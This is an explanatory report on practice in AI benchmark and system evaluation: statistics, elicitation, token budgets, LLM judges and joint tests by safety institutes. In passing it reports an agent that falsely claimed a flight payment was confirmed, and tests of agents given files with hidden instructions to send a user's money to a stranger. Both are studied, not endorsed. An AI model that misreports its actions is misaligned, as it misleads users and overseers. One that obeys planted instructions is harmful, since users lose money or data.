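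**Difficulty and saturation.** A test that is too easy or too hard cannot separate the models. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell them apart. If the broadband company's three candidates get 97%, 98% and 98%, the evaluator needs a harder test or has to choose on other grounds, such as price. Researchers in the Evaluating Evaluations Coalition found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) that nearly half of the benchmarks they studied were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks curated by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones, but keeping the test data hidden made no difference. Private questions may well still reduce contamination, which is why the Network recommends them. A saturated benchmark can still be used to check, for instance, whether a small, cheap model has caught up with the leaders.

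The Network recommends comparing a model's score with a baseline, often the performance of people on the same questions. A score of 83% looks promising if a company's own staff get 80%, but not if they get 97%. The baseline also has to be statistically sound, so testing two employees on 20 questions is not enough.

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of the many that someone could have asked. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error, which measures how much the score would vary from one such sample to another, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that gets 83 out of 100 has a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 76% to 90%, so a model that scores 80% may be just as good. The Network recommends using power analysis to calculate how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. An 80% chance of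 detecting a true difference between 83% and 80% requires about 2,600 questions per model. Fewer are needed if both models answer the same questions and the evaluator compares their results question by question.

Better statistics can help to some extent. NIST tested a more complex method, generalised linear mixed models, on the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But no statistical method can correct for testing the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues note that a small, well-designed set of questions can have higher construct validity than a large one, and it costs less to run. The Network also wants the questions to be varied, so that a quirk shared by many of them does not decide the result.

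The choice also depends on cost and on whether other evaluators have published results on the same benchmark. Evaluators can check their own results against published ones, but this makes them more likely to choose old and popular benchmarks, which are the most likely to be saturated.

### How often benchmark creators skip these steps

Benchmark creators often do not follow these practices, though much of this may sound obvious. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts then read them and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every article, an expert answered a fixed set of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure,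 its tasks, its scoring and its creators' claims.

| Step | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Creators defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Creators gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Creators compared it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Creators compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Creators compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Creators used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

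Even when creators provided a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases. People understand "harmlessness", for example, in many ways. 61.2% of the benchmarks measured something with several components. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area.

Whether a benchmark's creators argued for its validity does not settle whether it is valid, so the numbers do not show that half of all benchmarks are invalid. GSM8K has no error analysis, for example, yet Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid for grade-school maths. The experts' judgements also varied. When two of them reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. It also gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones, although evaluators probably run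 the famous ones far more often. Still, only a third of the benchmarks had a human baseline, a share low enough that these problems do not change the overall finding much. Evaluators who use an existing benchmark will often have to find or produce the missing evidence themselves.

The Network relied heavily on this paper, which lists UK AISI among its authors' affiliations. The Network's advice on defining a construct and justifying a benchmark repeats two of the paper's checklists almost word for word. Bean and colleagues wrote the checklists mainly for people who create benchmarks, though they say that others can use them to assess existing ones. Justifying a benchmark is harder for a third-party evaluator than for its creator, because the evaluator has to give "a clear rationale" for choices of tasks and scoring that someone else made, perhaps years ago and without recording the reasons.

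### What automation favours

The Network warns that deciding to automate a test can distort what evaluators measure, because they may end up measuring what a machine can score easily instead of what they care about. In the broadband example, a short program can check whether a reply contains the words "30 days", but not whether a worried customer would understand the reply or whether the model should have mentioned that the fee does not apply to people who move house.

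The review by Bean and colleagues fits this warning. Of the benchmarks it covered, 81.3% used exact matching, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the key, and 40.7% used no other scoring method. Fewer than 10% used complete real-life tasks. The review cannot prove why creators made these choices. They may have preferred tasks with one short answer because those are easy to mark, or they may have been interested in subjects where such answers exist.

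The Network advises evaluators to treat the choice to automate as an explicit step, and to ask whether automation serves the purpose without changing the construct. It regards automated tests as a complement to manual ones, useful for instance as a first screening alongside regular human review. The advice is good but oddly placed at the end of the guide's part on selection, after evaluators have surveyed and checked a list of benchmarks that mostly come with their scoring built in. They would do better to ask the question as soon as they have defined the construct, when they can still decide to have people read the replies.

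### The guide and the NIST draft

The guide's main source, the draft NIST AI 800-2, has a wider audience. NIST's announcement of 30 January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, names technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI as well as third-party evaluators. The draft has three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide follows the first two almost heading for heading but covers the third only through scattered advice, such as stating how uncertain a score is. The broadband company's evaluator could choose and run her test with the guide alone, but for help with wording her conclusions she would need the draft, which has a practice on reporting suitably qualified claims.

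The Network mostly adds advice for outsiders who test on a client's behalf. It describes its own steps for deciding what to measure as "high-level", and its clearest additions to them are a reminder to consider what the client wants to achieve and attention to small budgets. These additions may matter less than the fact that ten jurisdictions have now endorsed advice that began largely as one agency's draft.

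That draft does not seem to be final yet. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and in July the Network still cited the initial public version. The updates that NIST listed for its AI centre in early December include no final version, but this is weak evidence because they also omit the January draft.

NIST could still change the advice that the guide points to. The Princeton researchers want it to make reliability a separate objective alongside capability, which would affect the first decision an evaluator makes. They tested 14 leading models as agents in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which includes giving consistent results and coping with reworded requests, improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary, and the set of benchmarks was small. If the broadband company's model gave two customers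 different answers about the same fee, its average score might not reveal the problem, and an evaluator who defined her construct only as correct answers would have no reason to look for it.

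## Agreed practice on running a test

After choosing a benchmark, an evaluator must decide how to put its questions to each model and how to mark the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the full set of these procedures the "evaluation protocol". The evaluator must also decide whether to test every model under the same conditions or under the conditions that suit it best, and this choice affects most of the others.

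### Equal conditions or best performance

The Network says that marking, unlike answering, should always be the same for every model, with one set of criteria, one rubric and one grader. Otherwise a gap between two scores could come from the graders. Evaluators may improve a rubric after reading some early answers, but they must then mark the earlier answers again with the new version.

How strictly an evaluator should standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose the broadband company from the previous section already has a prompt that it will use with whichever of its three candidate models it buys. The evaluator should then test all three with that prompt and the same settings, because the company wants to know how they perform under those conditions. This also stops her from favouring the model she knows best.

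A prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse. The French government had this problem with compar:IA, a public platform where people compare language models' answers. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the platform at first gave no system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) to models with downloadable weights, while companies' own models typically came with one. A model called Chocolatine needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably, so users who saw its answers without one would have underrated it.

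Adapting the conditions to each model is right when the evaluator wants to know the most a model can do. If she tests whether a model could help a criminal break into a network, a poor result with a clumsy prompt is weak evidence that it couldn't, since the criminal may write a better one. Adapting is also right if the broadband company plans to tailor its prompt to the model it buys. She should then put similar effort into all three models, for instance by trying twenty prompts on each, because otherwise the scores will partly reflect differences in her effort.

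Published scores often come from tests whose conditions differ between models and may not be the best for each one. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how Anthropic changed its testing on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and gave it three tools. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, removed one tool and turned reasoning off. It averaged five trials for Opus 4.5, then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials. The paper's author also wrote OpenAI's critique of this benchmark, so this is partly a competitor's complaint. The changes were not improper, but readers cannot tell how much of the rise in scores came from better models.

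Outside evaluators have the same trouble when they try to match a developer's result. The research group Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixteen times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model averaged 55%, give or take 3 points, compared with the claimed score of 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not report the prompt or temperature they used.

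### Capability elicitation and the three data sets

Capability elicitation can be as simple as writing a clearer prompt. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists more elaborate techniques, such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise one another. Research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips them can therefore badly underestimate what a model can do.

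Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If the evaluator tries many prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, she divides the questions into three sets with no overlap:

- The exploratory set has about 2 to 5 items, which she studies by hand.
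- The tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, is for trying out prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set, typically 20–30%, is only for the final result.

With a benchmark of 400 items, she might use 4, 296 and 100. The work could then go like this:

1. She assigns the items to the three sets at random and writes down how she did it.
2. She reads the model's answers to the 4 exploratory items. Perhaps the model writes "The answer is B" where the grading program expects only "B", so the program marks correct answers as wrong. She fixes that first.
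3. She runs a plain prompt on the 296 tuning items and gets, say, 61%. This is her baseline.
4. She changes one thing at a time and runs the tuning items again. A clearer instruction brings the score to 66%, and more reasoning effort to 73%. She records every change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that she drops.
5. She fixes the prompt and settings, runs the 100 evaluation items, which she has not looked at until now, and reports that result. Suppose it is 70%.

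If she improves the prompt after a disappointing result, the 100 items become tuning items and she needs new ones. She may still repair faults unrelated to the model's ability, such as a broken tool. METR (2024), in its earlier guidance on testing agents, calls these "spurious" failures and allows evaluators to fix them even during the final test. She should try in good faith to overcome "real" failures on the development data, METR's equivalent of the tuning set, but any that remain in the final test count against the model.

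**Effect of holding items back.** By the standard-error formula in the previous section, a score of 70% on 100 items has a 95% margin of about ±9 points. The margin would be about ±4.5 points on all 400 items, so holding items back for the final test has doubled her uncertainty.

In return, she gets a score that her tuning has not inflated, though its margin of error is ±9 points. Suppose she instead tried twenty prompts on all 400 items, and each prompt had a true score of 70%. If their errors were independent, the best of the twenty would score about 74% by chance. Real prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but she would not know by how much. Her margin would be narrower, at ±4.5 points, but centred on a score that is too high.

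The percentages are only a starting point. The Network explains in a footnote that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. With 10,000 items, 300 would probably be enough for tuning, and the other 9,700 would bring the margin below one point. With 40 items, reserving a quarter for the final test gives her only 10 items and a margin of ±28 points, so she would do better to find tuning questions elsewhere. If she tests every model with the same prompt, fixed in advance by the client, she has nothing to tune and can report on nearly all the items.

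The Network's glossary describes a further safeguard, preregistration, as best practice in AI evaluation. Evaluators write down, review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start working with the model. This makes it harder for them to change the question after seeing the results. Unfortunately, the main text does not include preregistration among its steps, even though it takes little extra work.

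### Settings and computing budget

The Network asks evaluators to record and justify their settings for temperature, top_k and top_p, which affect how a language model chooses its words. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. Top_k limits the list to the *k* most likely tokens, while top_p keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen total.

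A model's answers still vary at temperature zero, even though it should always choose the most likely token and so give the same answer to the same prompt. One reason is that providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can slightly change the calculation. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that is enough to change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

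Evaluators should also record whether the model's safeguards were on, and describe any attempts to get around them. They should record reasoning effort just as carefully, since it controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort usually raises both the score and the cost, especially in advanced mathematics.

A similar choice is the token budget, the total amount a model may read and write during one attempt. UK AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual on hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. At the highest budget, a run cost about $10 on average and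 always less than $60. At that average, running 70 tasks five times each would cost about $3,500 per model.

The Network cites that March post, but UK AISI had newer results by early July. Its *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of hacking task the best models could complete with an 80% chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

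Both results come mostly from agents that write code and attack computer systems. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks per benchmark. The models could submit an answer, think again and submit another. In half of the runs, they were told whether each answer was right.

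| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
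| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The programming gains are small compared with those in UK AISI's July post, which reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. This is because McFadyen and colleagues counted only the gain above the upper end of the usual range, by which point most of the improvement had already happened. The FrontierMath result is less certain, since it comes from twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models.

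The result on Humanity's Last Exam matters most for users of the guide because it shows that evaluators cannot assume the budget is unimportant on an ordinary question-and-answer benchmark. The Network considers the effect of larger budgets "more relevant" to tests of agents, but the models answered these questions without any tools, and the gain was the largest in the table. Some of it came from the generous rules, which counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was right. Without feedback, the gain was still 8.3 points, compared with 11.9 with feedback.

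McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Even when every model gets the same budget, a small one can hide the advantage of a newer model that would have used more. But a larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. Irregular suggests dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the model mostly uses additional tokens on hopeless attempts. The lowest point is a sensible place to stop if money is short, but finding the limit of a model's ability may require a larger budget.

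### Repeated trials and how to combine them

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the Network recommends running several trials per item, as many as the budget allows, but does not give a number. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the Princeton researchers say repetition should be a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and they run every task five times.

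How much repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. If a model that scores 70% on 100 items has a 70% chance of getting each item right, five trials per item amount to 500 independent attempts, and the margin of error shrinks from ±9 points to ±4. If the model always gets the same 70 items right and the other 30 wrong, the extra trials only repeat the first result, and the margin stays at ±9 because the remaining uncertainty is about which questions the benchmark happened to include. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. The statistical method that NIST tested on 22 models can separate these sources of variation, so an evaluator can see whether to run more trials or look for more questions.

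The difference also matters to a client. The broadband company could have its staff answer the 30 questions that the model always gets wrong, but it can do much less about a model that might fail on any question.

An evaluator who runs several trials per item has to combine the results into one score. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of answering an item correctly on each independent attempt. In five attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, but its chance of succeeding at least three times is only 0.16.

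| Rule for five attempts | Result if each attempt succeeds 30% of the time | Result if each succeeds 70% of the time | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.70 | A user asks once and takes the answer |
| At least one success (pass@5) | 0.83 | 0.998 | Someone can recognise a right answer, or needs only one success |
| At least three successes | 0.16 | 0.84 | A product asks five times and goes with the majority |
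| Five successes | 0.002 | 0.17 | Every answer has to be right |

An evaluator could therefore report that the same model solves 83% or 16% of such items and be correct either way. A majority rule raises the score of a model that is usually right and lowers the score of one that is usually wrong. The Network asks evaluators to choose a rule that fits what they are measuring and to report which rule they used. The broadband company could not justify using pass@5, because a customer who asks about a fee does not get five answers and a way to tell which is correct. Pass@5 may suit a hacking test, because an attacker can try five times and see which attempt worked.

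Real attempts are not fully independent, and giving a model more of them may leave fewer tokens for each. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that shared the same total budget. On HealthBench, the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 50% to 78%, and on Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

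### Checking an LLM judge against people

Many open-ended answers need an LLM judge, which is itself a source of error. The Network recommends comparing the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics where possible, and considering whether a simple program could do the marking instead.

A high rate of agreement between judge and human can be largely due to chance. If each passed 80% of the replies at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this and is defined as (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the observed agreement in this example is 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53.

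Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured this in *Reliability without Validity*, using 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge chooses the better of two answers, 85% agreement with people corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the shortfall arises because the benchmark's human marks are preferences, which differ from person to person. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the best judge reached 0.88. But doing well on one benchmark did not guarantee doing well on the other, as Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

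Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, each gave almost the same verdicts every time but still favoured answers because of their position. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 50% of the time. Qwen chose its preferred position about 69% of the time. This bias cannot arise when a judge marks one answer at a time against a rubric. The researchers found little evidence that any of the 21 judges preferred long answers, an older worry about such judges.

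Some model judges grade simple material well enough to replace people. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), two people independently marked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already graded. Gemini's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was 0.97 and 0.93, about the same as the 0.95 between the two people. Gemini also showed no sign of favouring its own answers.

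German legal reasoning was harder to judge. In *BenGER* (2026), a GPT-5.4-mini judge had a kappa of 0.60 with human reviewers on whether a solution should pass. Its average mark was almost identical to theirs, so it might still be good enough to compare average scores. However, when tested as a substitute for an expert, it succeeded on solutions written by people but failed on those written by language models. The human sample was small, but the result should concern third-party evaluators, who need judges for answers written by models. The sample they check by hand should include answers from every model in the test.

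Evaluators can also use the human marks to correct the final score, and the Network mentions prediction-powered inference as a way to do this. To take its simplest form, suppose a judge passes 75% of 2,000 replies. People then mark a random tenth of them, 200 replies, and pass 71%, while the judge passed 76% of the same 200. The judge was 5 points too lenient on that sample, so the corrected score is 70%. The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in both the judge's marks and the correction.

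The Network does not specify how large the sample should be or how much agreement is enough. A single threshold would probably be wrong for most tests, but new evaluators get little help deciding. One reasonable benchmark is how well people agree with one another, which requires at least two people to mark the same answers.

### Code, trial runs and records

Much of the remaining advice is ordinary software practice. Evaluators should number each version of an evaluation so they can trace every result to the exact code that produced it. In the Network's example scheme, version 1.0.0 becomes 1.0.1 after a bug fix, 1.1.0 after an addition or adjustment, and 2.0.0 after a significant change to the design. If the broadband company's evaluator finds that her program marks "thirty days" wrong because the answer key has "30 days", she fixes the bug, raises the last digit of the version number and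 marks the affected answers again. Keeping the parts of the code separate lets her replace the grader without changing the part that sends questions to the models.

A tester should start with a small run, because a fault that costs a few dollars to find on 10 items could waste thousands in a full run. Before trying a larger run, she should check that the program saves the answers and that the scores are plausible. The Network suggests alternating between small runs to find faults and larger ones to confirm the repairs.

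Along with the average score, evaluators should keep full transcripts of the model's work and of the judge's marking, because a strange result may come from either. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompts, all settings, and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the software. Each log should be labeled with its purpose so that no one later mistakes a tuning run for the final test and quotes the 73% instead of the 70%.

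### Models in a degraded state

An evaluator can do all this well and still test the wrong thing, because the model behind a provider's service may not work as its developer intended. Many companies run the same downloadable model and sell access to it. Some quantise it, storing its numbers with less precision to save memory and money. Others may have bugs in the software that runs it, or errors in the chat template, the format that marks who wrote each part of a conversation. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026), written partly by employees of a company that measures such services, adds that providers may insert safety filters, rewrite prompts or send requests to a related model.

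The differences can be large enough to change a conclusion. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offered the same model, gpt-oss-120B. Their scores differed by up to 4.8 points on a combined measure of quality and 9.5 points on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam. That exam has only 30 questions, so 9.5 points is about three questions, and some of the spread may be chance. But Epoch AI also found that the choice of provider caused the widest swings in scores, according to the technology site The Decoder.

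The Network advises evaluators to record the provider and any known details of how it runs the model. It also advises them to check for a degraded model by comparing results on the exploratory set with published scores, and to investigate if the two are not broadly in line. The exploratory set has only four items, which can reveal garbled text or a broken template but are too few to detect a moderate loss of quality. A model that should score 70% will get at least two of the four right about 92% of the time, and one that has dropped to 60% will still do so about 82% of the time. The 296 tuning items, with a margin of about ±5 points, would be a much better check, provided the evaluator first copies the published prompt and settings as closely as possible.

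A commercial service may behave differently from the original model even when their benchmark scores closely match. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measured how far commercial services departed from a trusted copy of the same model, and found little detectable connection between those departures and accuracy on GPQA Diamond. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants a science score, but one who wants to know how the model writes, or when it refuses, could be testing something noticeably different from the original.

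For downloadable models, a more direct check is to run a trusted copy and compare the answers word by word. *DiFR* (2025) did this with five public services offering the small model Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. The services differed substantially in how closely they matched the trusted copy. A large difference did not prove poor quality, since it could come from heavy quantisation or just a different chat template.

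This check is impossible for models that only their developers can run. *compar:IA* found that an outsider cannot verify whether an answer comes from the model alone or whether the company has processed it, routed the request elsewhere or used tools. An evaluator may detect a change during a test by putting the same few dozen questions to the service at the start and end, but she has to ask the company what it ran.

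## Whether to test the model or the whole system

Most people use AI models through products. In its July 2026 post, the Singapore AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should therefore test the product, under conditions as close as possible to real use. A model with an excellent benchmark score may still fail once a company connects it to the company's documents, adds filters and lets customers talk to it over several turns.

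The institute accepts public benchmarks as a starting point but complains that they rarely resemble the work a product does. To test software that writes up medical appointments, for instance, it would use summaries of conversations between clinicians and patients instead of multiple-choice questions.

### Copying the deployed product

Suppose the broadband company from the earlier sections has chosen its model and now wants to let it handle refunds. Under the Singaporean method, its evaluator would work roughly like this:

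1. She identifies the risks. She lists what the system can do, how each ability could go wrong, which failures the safeguards cover and what happens if a safeguard breaks. A system that can pay out money needs more testing than one that only answers questions.
2. She rebuilds the environment. She reaches the system the way customers do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations, but in a sandbox where no real money moves.
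3. She constructs representative data. She maps the topics, types of failure and levels of difficulty, then writes cases for each. Some customers ask for a refund outright, some only hint at it, and some try to cheat.
4. She measures both the outcome and the route the system took to reach it.
5. She sets thresholds. Some failures are unacceptable at any rate, so the company has to fix each one and test again. For the rest, she compares the system with its previous version, with similar products or with human staff.

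If the system leaks a customer's address, she tests its parts separately to find out whether the fault is in a tool or in the filter on its replies.

This takes far more resources than running a public benchmark. The company has to share confidential data, and the evaluator needs people who know the industry and its laws. The institute suggests starting with a small sample. Evaluators can also generate more cases from a good initial set, provided experts check them against what real users write.

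### One refund and the ways to get it wrong

A customer returns a $60 router after 20 days, and the company's policy allows a full refund within 30. The system can fail in several ways, and no single metric detects them all.

| Failure | What the evaluator compares | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot says the limit is 14 days | The reply and the written policy | Accuracy |
| An agent pays $80 | The payment record and the correct amount | Correctness of the final state |
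| An agent says it has paid but has not | The reply and the payment record | Consistency between claims and actions |
| An agent pays $60 without checking who is asking | The steps it took and the required steps | Correct use of tools |

An evaluator who graded only the final message could not tell a false report of a refund from a true one. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case from a joint test by the Singaporean and South Korean institutes. An agent booking flights clicked a "Pay" button and reported seeing a message that confirmed the payment. Its tools had returned no such message, and the page still showed the payment form. The agent then added both flights to the user's calendar.

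The payment record does not show that the agent skipped the identity check, so the evaluator has to examine the steps it took. If the company prescribes a fixed procedure, she can compare the whole sequence of steps with that procedure. If the agent may choose its own steps, the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends checking milestones, such as whether it confirmed the customer's identity before paying. Comparing the whole sequence would penalise the agent for harmless changes of order.

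Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as customer-service agents and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation.

Testing can't establish that the agent will never make a wrong payment, though a company may decide to tolerate none. If the agent makes no wrong payments in 60 independent runs, the true error rate could still be almost 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 refunds a year would include nearly 500 wrong payments.

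### Why evaluators still test models

Thousands of products may share a model, so one model test can inform decisions about all of them. A system test covers one product, and its results may apply only until the company next changes its prompt. Model results are also easier to compare, because evaluators can give every model the same questions under the same conditions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists comparability among the open problems of its own approach, system testing, because results depend so heavily on context that they are "difficult to compare across deployments". It wants shared reporting standards that would allow comparisons without oversimplifying the context.

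Timing is another reason to test the model itself. A developer or government that has to decide whether a model is safe to release cannot wait for companies to build products with it. Once a model is available to download, a criminal can use it without any company's filters, so testers learn little about that danger from a good result for one product.

The right test therefore depends on the decision it will inform. The broadband company sensibly used a model test to compare its three candidates, since building three complete refund systems would have been wasteful, but it needs a system test before launch. A regulator worried that AI could help someone make biological weapons mostly needs to know about the model. Singapore's argument is most convincing for ordinary commercial failures, where the harm depends on a company's own rules and tools.

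### Joint tests in ten languages

The Network's members began by testing models and have been moving towards testing whole systems. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, list three published joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a mainly multilingual exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. They found no later one. The Network published its reports on the multilingual and agent exercises as research papers in January 2026.

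*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The members produced more than 6,000 new translations of the prompts and judged the answers in their own languages.

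On average, the reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Answers in most languages were slightly worse than those in English, but the gap was never more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in other languages, which surprised the researchers. These figures come from a single run with few reviewers per language, so small gaps mean little.

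Local context mattered even though this was a test of models, and translation alone could not fix some prompts. One was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer would have been legal there.

The LLM judge was also less reliable in some languages, disagreeing with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Across languages, the most common cause of disagreement was answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers.

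### From answers to actions

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise on agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some users made plainly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The remaining requests were vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

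The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. In the multilingual exercise, the best results for a category had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think the results may indicate that models become much less safe once they can act, but the two exercises used different models and tasks and counted failures differently. The agents' pass rates reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour, because an agent that could not operate its tools failed a harmless task even if it did no damage. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in failures of execution.

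Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. On leaks, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers concluded that the models were worse at carrying out hidden instructions in Farsi, and expect them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

The designers kept safeguards to a minimum to expose basic weaknesses, so this was not quite a system test in the Singaporean sense, and a finished product might do better. The simulated tools were also imperfect. For example, the search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, did not support a common search format from the real site, and agents often used that format anyway.

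System tests need local knowledge, which the exercise used only in part. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, and for the Hindi version Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian users would recognise. But Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and found no record of Kenya running any. The LLM judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice grading errors in Kiswahili had little control over the grader. Differences in wealth do not fully explain the division of work, because Canada has no documented runs either. The records do not show whether the two countries chose their roles.

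In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams examined how much the set-up around a model matters. They gave two other models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, and changed one setting at a time. Adding instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. When the agents lost their Python tool, for example, they ran Python from the command line instead. This gives some support to testing the model rather than the whole system, since small changes to the surrounding software made little difference. But the teams tried only a few changes, and a company's product may differ from a test set-up in dozens of ways.

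In the earlier tests, doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, but the newer models in UK AISI's later tests kept improving well beyond 5 million. Good advice about settings can evidently go out of date within a year.

### The same tasks in two environments

The bilateral test by Singapore and South Korea came closer to real products. Each institute designed six everyday tasks, such as preparing for a new employee or answering a customer about a late delivery. Baek and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would mishandle sensitive information during ordinary work, when nobody was attacking them. The agents used email, calendars and databases through widely used connecting software, and another language model played the user.

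The two institutes agreed on the tasks and the marking criteria but built their test environments independently. Each ran three models ten times on all 12 tasks, making 720 runs in total. They used the same LLM judge, which marked correctness and safety separately. These are the results for the six tasks that Singapore designed:

| Model | Fully correct runs, Singapore's environment | Fully correct runs, South Korea's environment | Fully safe runs, Singapore's environment | Fully safe runs, South Korea's environment |
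|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 47% |

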